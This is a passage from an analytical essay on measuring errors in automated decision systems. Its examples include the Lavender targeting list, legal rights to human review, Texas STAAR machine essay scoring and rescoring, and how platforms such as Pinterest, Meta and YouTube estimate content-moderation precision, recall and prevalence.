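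A 90% accuracy rate could not show which people had been misidentified. It is an average over the whole list, and some groups may have had much higher error rates. Lavender used phones to identify suspects. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said that suspects often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or another man, and that this caused most of the system's mistakes. Checking that the target was male would not have caught these errors, because the person now carrying the phone was also male.

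The result also depends on how the checkers decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone records and intelligence as the system, they could have repeated its mistakes. And the figure would describe only the list at the time of the check. The error rate could have risen later if the army marked people on weaker evidence, or if people changed phones more often as they fled their homes.

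The sample also could not show that a strike would be lawful or proportionate. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked the marked people at home at night, with their families present. A strike on a correctly identified militant could therefore kill many other people and still count as correct in the 90% figure.

How much the sample matters depends on which account is true. If analysts independently examined every target, as the army says, Lavender's error rate was not the error rate of the strikes, and the main question is how many of its mistakes the analysts caught. If they spent 20 seconds on each target, they probably missed most of the mistakes. Records of how often analysts rejected a person Lavender had marked, and a blind review of a random sample of approved targets, would help settle this.

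Later evidence adds to the doubts about Lavender but doesn't settle that question. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked breaking the laws of war. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that concluded Lavender violates international humanitarian law. No independent measurement of Lavender's accuracy appears to have been published.

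Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that approving strikes one at a time reveals almost nothing about the total result once a system produces targets by the thousand. The article is an opinion piece and strongly critical of Israel, but this point applies to any stopping rule based only on an error rate. A slow process that is wrong on 20% of 100 people harms 20, while a faster one that is wrong on 10% of 37,000 harms 3,700. An operator who judges only by the percentage would count the second process as an improvement. The rule should therefore also limit the total number of serious errors, and the operator should reconsider the machine's approval whenever it starts to decide many more cases.

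## Letting people call up any case, with evidence from Texas exam scoring

Alarms and stopping rules respond to counts of errors across many cases. They don't help an applicant who knows that the machine misread one file, or a clerk who notices a fault before it shows up in the audit. Human-initiated review lets either person send the case to a reviewer.

### What the people asking need

The operator should take requests for review from staff as well as from the people affected, because people seldom complain about a mistake in their own favour. The operator also has to tell people that a machine decided their case, what it decided and how to ask for a review, since they can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

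Suppose a clerk finds a misread invoice and wants to see others with the same layout. The clerk needs a search that covers every automated case, including those closed by fixed rules. It must search the original documents, because a search of the fields the machine extracted could miss the invoices it misread.

A request for review does the most good before the decision takes effect. Texas keeps its high school test scores preliminary until July so that school districts have time to ask for rescoring, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). If a decision has to take effect at once, as with a payment, people need a way to request review afterwards and a remedy such as a refund. The deadline for requests should leave people time to notice the harm, since a supplier may not notice an underpayment for a month.

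A fee discourages hopeless requests, but it also shuts out people who are right but can't risk the money. If a review costs \$50 unless it succeeds, someone with a 30% chance of success pays \$35 on average. The risk of a worse result also discourages people from asking.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to change the decision, and should judge the case before seeing the machine's answer. The result should go to both the person who requested the review and whoever maintains the router, in case it reveals a systematic error.

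### Legal rights to human review

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards.

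An operator can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends, because European regulators don't count token approval as human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But Article 22 relies on the affected person to ask for a review, so it does little to uncover mistakes in that person's favour.

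Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives powers to the people who oversee a high-risk system, not to the people affected by its output. High-risk uses include scoring exams and examining visa applications. The system's design must allow overseers to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse its output in any situation. The power to override or reverse output is of little use in practice if overseers can't find the cases that need it. Article 14 was originally due to apply to these uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so an operator needs to check which date is in force.

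The US Social Security system can review disability awards that nobody appealed. When an administrative law judge grants someone benefits, the claimant has no reason to object, and the hearing usually has no opposing party who might. The agency's Appeals Council can therefore take up a case on its own initiative within 60 days of the decision. It finds cases through random samples, targeted samples and referrals from the staff who carry out the decisions. If the agency hasn't issued a final decision within 110 days of the judge's decision, it generally has to start paying benefits while the review continues, and the claimant can keep those payments unless they involved fraud.

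These judges are human, but the same gap arises when a machine grants requests. In the Canadian visa system, for example, no applicant has a reason to appeal a mistaken approval, so only a random audit or a request from someone else, such as an officer, would reveal it.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Let $e$ be the automated error rate, $a$ the share of wrong decisions that people challenge and $b$ the share of right decisions that they challenge. If reviewers make no mistakes, they overturn every wrong decision that reaches them and no right ones. The overturn rate is then

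$$V = \frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)b}$$

Suppose the machine is wrong on 2% of its 90,000 weekly decisions, and people challenge 20% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. They challenge 360 of the 1,800 wrong decisions and 882 of the 88,200 right ones. Reviewers overturn 360 of the 1,242 challenged decisions, or 29%, although only 2% of all decisions were wrong.

Dividing the share of challenges that succeed by the share that fail makes the relationship clearer:

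$$\frac{V}{1-V} = \frac{e}{1-e}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The overturn rate therefore depends as much on $a/b$, which measures how well people pick out the wrong decisions, as on the machine's accuracy. In the example, people are 20 times as likely to challenge a wrong decision as a right one.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong decisions challenged | Right decisions challenged | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
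| 2% | 20% | 1% | 29% |
| 4% | 20% | 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 67% |
| 2% | 20% | 20% | 2% |

The overturn rate rises from 29% to 45% if either the machine makes twice as many errors or people make half as many mistaken challenges, so an operator who saw only the overturn rate couldn't tell which had happened. The overturn rate equals the machine's error rate only when people challenge right and wrong decisions equally often.

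The number of successful challenges is more informative than the overturn rate because it sets a minimum for the machine's errors. If reviewers are right to overturn 360 decisions, the machine made at least 360 errors, which is 0.4% of its decisions. Comparing this count with a random audit gives an estimate of how many errors the challenges miss. If the week's audit of 900 cases finds 18 errors, the machine made about 1,800 in total, so people successfully challenged about a fifth of them. With a sample of that size, the true share could be from about 13% to 34%.

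Challenges find errors efficiently. At six minutes each, reviewing the 1,242 challenged decisions takes about 124 hours and corrects 360 errors, while the audit takes 90 hours and corrects 18. But challenges leave 1,440 wrong decisions in place, and these probably affect people who didn't know they could ask for a review or couldn't afford to.

### How Texas scores written answers

Texas offers a rare chance to compare the two safeguards on the same machine, because the state has published results from a large random sample and newspapers have reported what happened to scores that schools challenged. The machine scores answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which affect whether students graduate or have to take remedial classes. The state also uses the tests to grade schools from A to F.

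In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency began using an automated scoring engine for written answers. The company Cambium Assessment programmed it to reproduce human readers' scores. The engine measures spelling, grammar, sentence variety and other features, including some related to meaning. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't generate text.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the system handled 9,690,388 answers to 24 questions on the reading and language arts tests. Eight of the questions asked for essays and 16 for short answers. The engine produced scores for the answers, and the system sorted them in four steps:

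1. Fixed rules gave zero to some answers, including blank ones, refusals such as "I don't know", and essays that were very short or mostly copied. These didn't go to a human reader.
2. A random draw sent about 10% of answers to human readers.
3. Signs of unusual wording or unusual scores sent another 2% to experts.
4. Low confidence sent a further 16% to human readers.

Human readers didn't see the engine's score, and their score became final. The remaining 71.8% of answers, about 7 million, kept the engine's score.

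The low-confidence group was larger than planned. The cut-off was the lowest 10% of confidence scores, but Cambium reprogrammed the engine on that spring's answers after testing ended. If either the original or the reprogrammed version gave an answer a low confidence score, the system sent that answer to a human.

### What the random sample found

The engine agreed with human readers about as often as the readers agreed with each other. The table shows the state's figures for the random sample, averaged across questions. Each essay has one score for ideas and another for language conventions, such as grammar and spelling. The engine combines two models for each score, and the table compares each model with one of the two human readers.

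| Type of answer | Two human readers gave the same score | Engine gave the same score as humans |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer worth 1 point | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Short answer worth 2 points | 75.8% | 78.5% |
| Essay: ideas, 0–3 points | 64.1% | 65.7% and 69.1% |
| Essay: conventions, 0–2 points | 68.9% | 67.3% and 72.1% |

The first two rows make the engine look somewhat better than it should. They compare its scores with the final human score, which an expert settled if two readers disagreed, while the human figures compare one reader with another. The essay rows are a fairer test, and on essays the engine did about as well as a second human reader.

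The random sample also provides evidence about the complaint that the engine gave too many zeros. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that critics pointed to a jump in zeros in the first round of computer-graded tests, while officials gave other explanations, including the large number of students retaking the tests. In the spring 2024 sample, human readers gave zero for ideas more often than the engine did at all eight grade levels. Humans gave zero to 47% of fifth-grade essays, while the engine gave zero to 38%. This is good evidence that the engine's own scoring wasn't unusually harsh that spring, though the sample excludes zeros assigned by fixed rules.

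Low confidence also helped identify answers that the engine and a human would score differently. The engine matched the human score on only 72.5% of the short answers it scored with low confidence, compared with 87.1% in the random sample. Humans also agreed with each other less often on the low-confidence answers, so many of these were hard to score.

The state drew the random sample before it sorted answers by confidence. The 87.1% agreement rate therefore includes many hard answers that would have gone to people anyway. If low-confidence answers made up about 18% of the sample, agreement on the other short answers would be about 90%. An operator who wants the automated error rate should report the automated cases separately, which the state could do from its existing data.

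The published results have some weaknesses. Cambium evaluated its own engine, and it reprogrammed the engine using part of the random sample, including about 29% of the sample's short answers. It used most of these to train the new models and the rest to test them. An engine usually does better on answers it has already learned from. The separate test set gave a similar average for short answers, 87.8%, but it came mainly from answers on which two human readers had agreed, so it was probably easier. A cleaner design would randomly split the sample and keep one part only for measuring errors.

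### The zeros that no human checked

The random draw excluded answers that a fixed rule had automatically scored zero. These made up less than 2% of short answers but about 10% of essays, or more than 300,000. Essays received this zero mainly because they had eight words or fewer, or because at least 80% of the text exactly matched the passage, question or directions.

Most of these zeros may well be right, since scoring a blank page takes no expertise. But the rule for copied text could wrongly give a zero to a student who quotes a long passage and adds a brief but sensible argument. The audit could not find such errors, because none of these essays could enter the sample.

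Filling the gap would take little work. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen essays from this group and agreed with every zero, they could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the zeros were wrong. That would still allow for roughly 1,000 mistaken zeros statewide.

### What happened when schools asked

Parents can't request a rescore directly. Under the rules in the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the school district's testing staff must submit the request within a set period, and a person then rescores the answer. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports a \$50 fee, which the district pays only if the score stays the same. A rescore can't lower the student's score.

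The statewide counts in the table come from Menchaca and the Longview News-Journal. The Dallas figures come from the News-Journal and from Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises Menchaca's article.

| Spring tests | Requests statewide | Share raised | Submitted by Dallas | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% |
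| 2025 | 21,620 | About 28% | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | About 21% | More than 5,100 tests | 34% |

Dallas's 2024 count is higher than the state's, so the two probably counted different things, such as individual answers and whole tests. The 2025 statewide share is from July, when the agency was still working through requests.

The 2024 random sample helps explain Dallas's 43%, since both are from the same year. In that sample, the engine's final score for ideas differed from the human score on about 46% of essays. This score is the sum of two readings and runs from 0 to 6. The average human and engine scores were nearly equal, so the human score was probably higher on about a fifth of essays and lower on slightly more than that. Human rescoring of randomly chosen essays would therefore raise many scores even if the engine were as good as a human reader. Dallas could get a larger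 share of scores raised than random selection would because its staff could choose answers that looked too low.

This comparison is approximate because Dallas's requests could include short answers and answers that humans had scored first, and rescoring may differ from ordinary scoring. It still shows that 43% isn't the engine's error rate, and that much of that figure could come from ordinary disagreement about essays.

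Because scores can't fall, the results show only the part of that disagreement that raises them. Suppose a second reading would raise 20% of essays by one point and lower another 20% by one point. The average would stay the same if both kinds of correction counted, but under the Texas rule it rises by 0.2 points. A district that submits many essays can therefore gain on a district that submits none, even if their students write equally well. The rule protects students who ask for a second reading, and far fewer might ask without it, but it prevents the process from finding scores that are too high.

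The statewide figures from 2025 to 2026 also show why the overturn rate is a poor measure of accuracy. The share of requests that succeeded fell from about 28% to 21%, while the number of raised scores roughly doubled to more than 13,300. The engine's accuracy may have changed, but a simpler explanation is that districts submitted three times as many tests and chose them less selectively. Menchaca quotes the director of a school accountability centre, who attributed the increase in requests to greater awareness of the process.

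Human readers had originally scored 42% of the tests whose scores went up in 2026, so the corrections can't all count as the engine's mistakes. Humans score only about a quarter of answers, which means their scores are over-represented among the corrections. They aren't necessarily less accurate than the engine, though, because the system sends them the answers that are hardest for it to score.

### Who benefits from asking

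The Longview News-Journal describes a Dallas high school that submitted 59 tests for review in 2025. Scores rose on 22 of them, and seven students went from failing their English test to passing it, which let one stay in an athletics period with the basketball team and gave another room for an additional advanced class. The results came weeks after the school year ended, and until then students who had passed believed they had failed.

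Rescoring can also benefit schools. The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* (2026) reports that rescoring raised the scores of 38 schools in Arlington, some by a whole letter grade. Texas can take over a district whose schools keep failing, so districts have a strong reason to submit tests that could change a rating, whether or not those tests are the most likely to contain an error.

The fee makes access uneven. At \$50 for each unchanged test, Dallas's requests in 2025 would have cost about \$176,000. Alpine, a district of about 900 students, submitted 79 tests, and about 37% of the scores went up, which would leave a bill of roughly \$2,500. The Dallas high school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would risk \$50 for a second opinion. In 2026 more than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks made requests. Students elsewhere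 probably kept equally wrong scores because nobody asked for a review, though some of the other districts may have had few doubtful scores.

### The third-grade results

Ordinary disagreement is a less convincing explanation for the 2025 rescoring of third-grade tests. Statewide, about 70% of the tests districts submitted received a higher score. Dallas submitted roughly 450, and 85% went up. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale.

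Differences that large were unusual in the previous year's random sample. The engine and human readers differed by two or more points on ideas in 7.2% of third-grade essays, and on conventions in 7.5%. A gain of four points usually requires a big difference on one of these scores or a substantial one on both. Dallas may have picked out many of the few essays with such errors, but the pattern is concentrated enough to deserve its own investigation.

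The 2024 data offer two possible explanations for what went wrong in 2025. Fixed rules gave an automatic zero to about 16% of third-grade essays, the highest share of any grade, and correcting a mistaken zero could raise a score by several points. The engine was also stricter than human readers on third-grade conventions, giving the top score to 9% of essays, compared with 16% for humans. Neither fact proves what went wrong in 2025, when students took a different test.

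The 2025 requests should be compared with the random sample from the same year, with third-grade essays reported separately. To check directly for large errors, Texas could draw a new sample that includes the automatic zeros. Suppose 2% of third-grade essays were scored at least four points too low. With about 357,000 third-graders, as in 2024, that would affect around 7,000 children. A random sample of 150 essays would have a 95% chance of including at least one such error, and checking a few hundred more could show whether it was isolated.

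### The state's reply and the court ruling

The Texas Education Agency argues that the changed scores don't show a fault in automated scoring. In a reply to Alpine's superintendent, an official wrote that people also vary in how they score writing, that districts usually submit tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of going up, and that requests concern both human and machine scores. The 2024 random sample supports the first point, and the 2026 results show that corrections affect both kinds of score. But none of these arguments explains why third grade did so much worse than the other grades in 2025.

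The agency also points out that few scores change. In 2026, scores changed on less than 0.5% of written answers on reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This is a minimum for the share of scores that were wrong, because nobody rescored most of the other answers. We can't conclude from it that more than 99.5% of scores were right, just as we can't conclude from 360 successful challenges in the running example that the other 89,640 decisions were correct.

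Cost is the state's strongest argument for keeping the engine. The state estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and an extra \$15–20 million a year. Hand scoring would also delay results. But these costs don't rule out better checks. Even if each additional reading cost \$50, a separate audit of 1,000 third-grade essays would cost \$50,000.

A group of districts sued the state education commissioner in 2024, partly over automated scoring. In July 2025 a Texas appeals court ruled against them. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that the state's experts had supported the method's validity and reliability "in great detail", the Longview News-Journal reports. He reasoned that when a person rescores a test and gives it a different score, this shows that the person and the engine disagreed, but not which of them was right.

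That reasoning is sound for a single essay. But even though no essay has a perfectly objective score, comparing the scores of many essays with those given by blind human readers, as in 2024, could show whether third-grade scoring was unusually poor in 2025.

The agency says it compares the engine with human readers throughout scoring. If the engine doesn't match them closely enough, the agency pauses it, reprograms it and rescores the affected answers. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy, worries about this monitoring over time. "People stop checking," he told The Austin Chronicle. Publishing the random-sample results every year, by grade and question, would let outsiders see whether that happens.

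### Automatic rescoring near a boundary

Since the high school tests of December 2025, Texas has automatically sent essays for human rescoring when a student is one point short of the next performance level, so this kind of review depends less on who asks. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, a new state law requires this from the 2027–28 school year, and the agency chose to start early.

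The rule directs human work to essays where a small error has large consequences. It also helps students whose district wouldn't have paid to request a review. Bot Mutiny notes that one district responded by requesting reviews for students who were two points short. The free reviews may have let the district spend its money on this next group.

The rule can also catch errors in essay scores that an engine gave with high confidence, because such a score may still leave a student one point short of passing.

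The rule applies only to scores below the passing mark, so it raises the number of students who pass even if the original scoring is fair on average. Suppose 1,000 students are one point short and another 1,000 have just enough points to pass. If a second reading would raise 20% of scores and lower 20%, about 200 of the first group would now pass. About 200 of the second group would fail on a second reading, but nobody checks them. Texas may reasonably prefer to give students the benefit of the doubt, but it should account for the rule when it compares pass rates from before and after December 2025, because part of any improvement could come from the rule.

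### A correction that didn't involve the engine

In September 2026 the state raised the scores of about 27,200 students, but this wasn't evidence about the engine. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the changes affected very brief typed answers, such as a number or a single word, and that the engine had scored none of them. Content experts look each year for answers that deserve credit but don't fit the original scoring rules. An official gave the example of a student who typed "ferst" instead of "first". As with individual requests, no scores went down, according to *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026).

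This review covered more than 1.6 million tests and raised the scores on 1.7% of them. It helped about twice as many students as the year's 64,489 individual requests did, and no district had to ask or pay for it. When many wrong scores have the same cause, correcting the rule and rescoring everyone helps students whose schools never noticed the problem.

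## What content moderation shows about sampling and appeals

Social media platforms leave many decisions about posts to software, which can remove a post that follows the rules or leave up one that breaks them. The author of a removed post usually finds out and can appeal, but the platform may not learn that it left up a harmful post unless another user reports it. To measure both kinds of mistake, a platform needs a random sample of the posts it removed and another of the posts it left up.

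### One sample of removals and one of what stayed up

The sample of removed posts measures precision, the share of removals that were correct. The sample of posts left up shows how many violations the platform missed. Together, the two samples give recall, the share of all violating posts that the platform removed.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and removes 10,000. Reviewers check 1,000 of the removed posts and find that 50 broke no rule, so precision is 95% and about 9,500 removals were right. They also check 1,000 of the 990,000 posts left up and find five violations, which suggests that the platform missed about 4,950. Recall is then

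$$\frac{9{,}500}{9{,}500+4{,}950} = 66\%$$

This estimate is rough because five violations in 1,000 posts are consistent with a true rate from 0.16% to 1.2%, so recall could be between about 45% and 86%. Checking more removed posts would hardly narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the posts left up.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare. In this example it is 99.5%, but software that removed nothing would be correct on 98.6% of the posts.

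Platforms usually measure missed violations by prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content. One harmful post with a million views therefore counts for more than 1,000 posts with ten views each. Prevalence is closer to the harm users experience than a count of posts, but it doesn't measure how well the software detects violations, since it can fall because people post harmful material less often.

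### How Pinterest samples what people saw

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run daily for over a year. For each policy, it works as follows:

1. The system lists every post that at least one user saw that day, with its number of views.
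2. It multiplies each post's views by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Posts without a score get a typical one, and a small constant keeps every post's chance of selection above zero.
3. A random draw picks a fixed number of posts, with chances roughly proportional to these weights.
4. A language model receives the written policy and each selected post, and returns a verdict with a short reason.
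5. The system estimates prevalence with a 95% confidence interval, for the whole platform and for parts of it, such as one country or the search page.

The estimate uses inverse-probability weighting, as in the invoice example. A post's chance of selection is already proportional to its views, so the views cancel out and the estimate becomes

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i Y_i/(s_i+\epsilon)}{\sum_i 1/(s_i+\epsilon)}$$

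where $s_i$ is the risk score of the $i$-th selected post, $\epsilon$ is the small constant, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the post breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If two posts have equal views and scores of 0.8 and 0.02, the first is about 40 times as likely to be selected and counts for about a fortieth as much.

Across three policies, samples selected using the risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Relying on them too heavily made the estimate less precise. When the simulation raised each score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary scores, because a few low-risk posts with huge weights dominated the estimate.

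When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of the three policies. This lets it detect a relative change of about 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next, with 80% power. By the paper's formulas, a simple random sample of views would need roughly 120,000 labels a day to detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.53%, a relative change of 6%. When Pinterest relied on human reviewers, it could measure prevalence only monthly or quarterly.

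A larger change triggers an alert. Pinterest then has the language model label the same posts again, and policy experts check the violations that most affect the estimate before the company accepts the change as real.

### When the language model mislabels posts

In Pinterest's system, a language model does most of the reviewing, so the system is a random audit only where people check the model's work. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, it compares the model's labels with those of policy experts and with the majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample, and the company regularly tests the model on new cases labelled by experts.

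False flags distort the estimate of prevalence most when violations are rare, just as reviewers' mistaken objections do in an audit. If 0.1% of posts break the rules, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts gives a measured prevalence of 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. About half the posts it flags are harmless.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. As a rule of thumb, it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the rate of false flags reaches about a tenth of measured prevalence. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, that threshold is one false flag in 10,000 harmless posts. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless posts and find no false flags to show that the rate was below the threshold. Checking the posts the model flagged would be quicker.

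Switching models can also be mistaken for a change on the platform. On expert-labelled cases for one policy, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single trained reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught four points more. Both models are now superseded, but the gap between them shows why Pinterest repeats its checks whenever it changes models.

The system measures only what people saw, so it can't detect wrongful removals. A violation found in the sample can also stay up, because the system's labels don't trigger removals. Outsiders know how the system works, but Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential.

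### Published prevalence at Meta and YouTube

Meta and YouTube have published prevalence estimates for years, but in different forms. Meta gives separate figures for different kinds of violation. Its first estimate for hate speech on Facebook, from the third quarter of 2020, was 0.10–0.11% of views. YouTube publishes a single "violative view rate" covering all its community guidelines except spam. Its first figure, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16–0.18%.

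These numbers can't show which platform was safer. Facebook's figure covers one kind of violation, while YouTube's covers many. Each company also applies its own rules, so a platform that bans more will have a higher prevalence of violations even if its users see the same things. The figures also count different kinds of views, since a Facebook user may only scroll past a post, while a YouTube user watches a video.

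Published figures on wrongful removals came later. According to Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, a group of independent experts recommended in 2019 that Facebook publish precision and recall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to include data on the precision of its enforcement worldwide.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language.

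The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a common template for this duty. Platforms use it to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", separately for each type of moderation system, and to describe how they calculated these figures. They also report a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that went to illegal or prohibited content. For very large platforms, the first reports in this format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026.

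The wording on recall is confusing, because nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone. The missed violations are all among the posts that stayed up. The instructions also set no sampling method, minimum sample size or margin of error. A platform could therefore fill in every box without drawing a random sample.

### What the first common reports contain

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first reports from eight large platforms, all of which gave an overall figure for recall. The first three columns of the table show what the platforms reported.

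The last column is a consistency check. Let $v$ be the share of violating items in the data a platform used, $A$ its accuracy, $P$ its precision and $R$ its recall. The software misses $v(1-R)$ of the items and wrongly removes $vR(1-P)/P$. These are all its errors, so they add up to $1-A$, which gives

$$v = \frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
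|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1.1% |
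| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

The calculation assumes that each platform's three figures come from the same data. Snapchat's can't, because no set of items could produce all three. Its owner, Snap, issued a second version of its report on April 1, 2026, which may have different figures. Other platforms may have averaged several systems or used different data for each figure, in which case the last column doesn't apply to them.

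If the assumption holds for Pinterest, TikTok and X, about three-quarters or more of the items they tested were violations. That can't be true of everything people post, so these platforms probably tested their software on content that users or other systems had already flagged. Recall measured this way leaves out violations that were never flagged.

Facebook's recall is lower than TikTok's (52% against 93.8%), but Facebook's data seem much closer to a sample of everything on the platform. Ranking the platforms by recall could therefore penalise the ones that searched hardest for their own mistakes.

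YouTube's recall of 0.15% is the strangest figure. Taken literally, it means the software caught about one violation in 670. Software that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube may have counted only removals made without human involvement, or calculated recall in some other way.

The breakdown by language was also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content.

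Davy argued that the accuracy figures platforms had published under the DSA were essentially meaningless, and that the law otherwise required only counts, such as the number of removals and appeals. The new template partly addresses this criticism by requiring precision, recall and a measure of exposure. But for the figures to be comparable, platforms would also need to draw a random sample from a defined set of content and report the sample size and margin of error.

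The DSA also requires platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but outsiders can't sample them to check whether decisions were right, because the records don't include the content or let anyone trace it. The database also appears to be incomplete. YouTube reported about 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its rules, but the database contained only about 170,000 such actions.

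### What 165 million appeals show

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Act took effect. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, so appeals correct mistakes on a very large scale. The share of all decisions that were wrong may differ from 30%, because the overturn rate depends heavily on which decisions people choose to challenge. The figure also doesn't separate decisions made by software from those made by people.

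If the reversals were right, at least that many decisions were wrong. Only a random sample that included decisions nobody appealed could show the actual error rate.

Appeals can still reveal a change. Davy describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. This suggests that Meta wrongly removed more posts than before. But if wrongful removals only doubled along with total removals, precision stayed the same. Random samples of removals from before and after the increase would show whether precision changed.

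User reports can't replace a sample of the content that stayed up. At Pinterest, the prevalence of prohibited content correlates only weakly with the number of user reports the company confirms. Some people look for prohibited content and don't want to report it.

Reporting content doesn't always lead to human review either. Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) counts 741,820 notices about allegedly illegal content on YouTube in the first half of 2025. Google processed 221,631 of them, about 30%, with no human involvement.

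### When an outside body sees the content

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre compared platforms' decisions with the platforms' own rules. It disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases where it saw the content. It disagreed with 52% of decisions to remove content and 63% of decisions to leave it up.

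Those cases are a small and unusual part of the centre's work. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the centre decided for the user by default. Over all 10,285 decisions, the share of platform decisions that broke the platform's own rules could be from 17% to 88%, depending on what the missing content contained. This range is widest for suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but saw the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those.

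Campaign groups also chose many of the cases. Three organisations that work against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the platform had left the content up and the centre saw it. The centre disagreed with the platforms in 68% of them. For digiQ, a Slovak group that mostly submitted hate speech in Slovak, the figure was 84%. These groups were looking for posts that the platforms should have removed, so one would expect a high rate even if such mistakes were rare.

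The Slovak cases are still valuable evidence. A group that knows the language can quickly find a weakness that a platform-wide sample might miss, and the platform could then sample Slovak posts separately to measure it. The DSA's breakdown by language should reveal such gaps, so the missing language figures are a serious omission.

The centre's decisions aren't binding. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

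### Has an audit changed a platform's automation?

No platform appears to have published a case in which a random audit found too many errors and led the company to change its automation, though several have published something close.

In January 2025, Meta announced an effort to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. As part of that effort, it reported "more targeted deployment of automated systems" in the third quarter. Meta had published no precision data before the announcement, and it presents its new data as a measure of progress. The data may help Meta judge the change in deployment, but nothing in Meta's account suggests that an audit prompted it.

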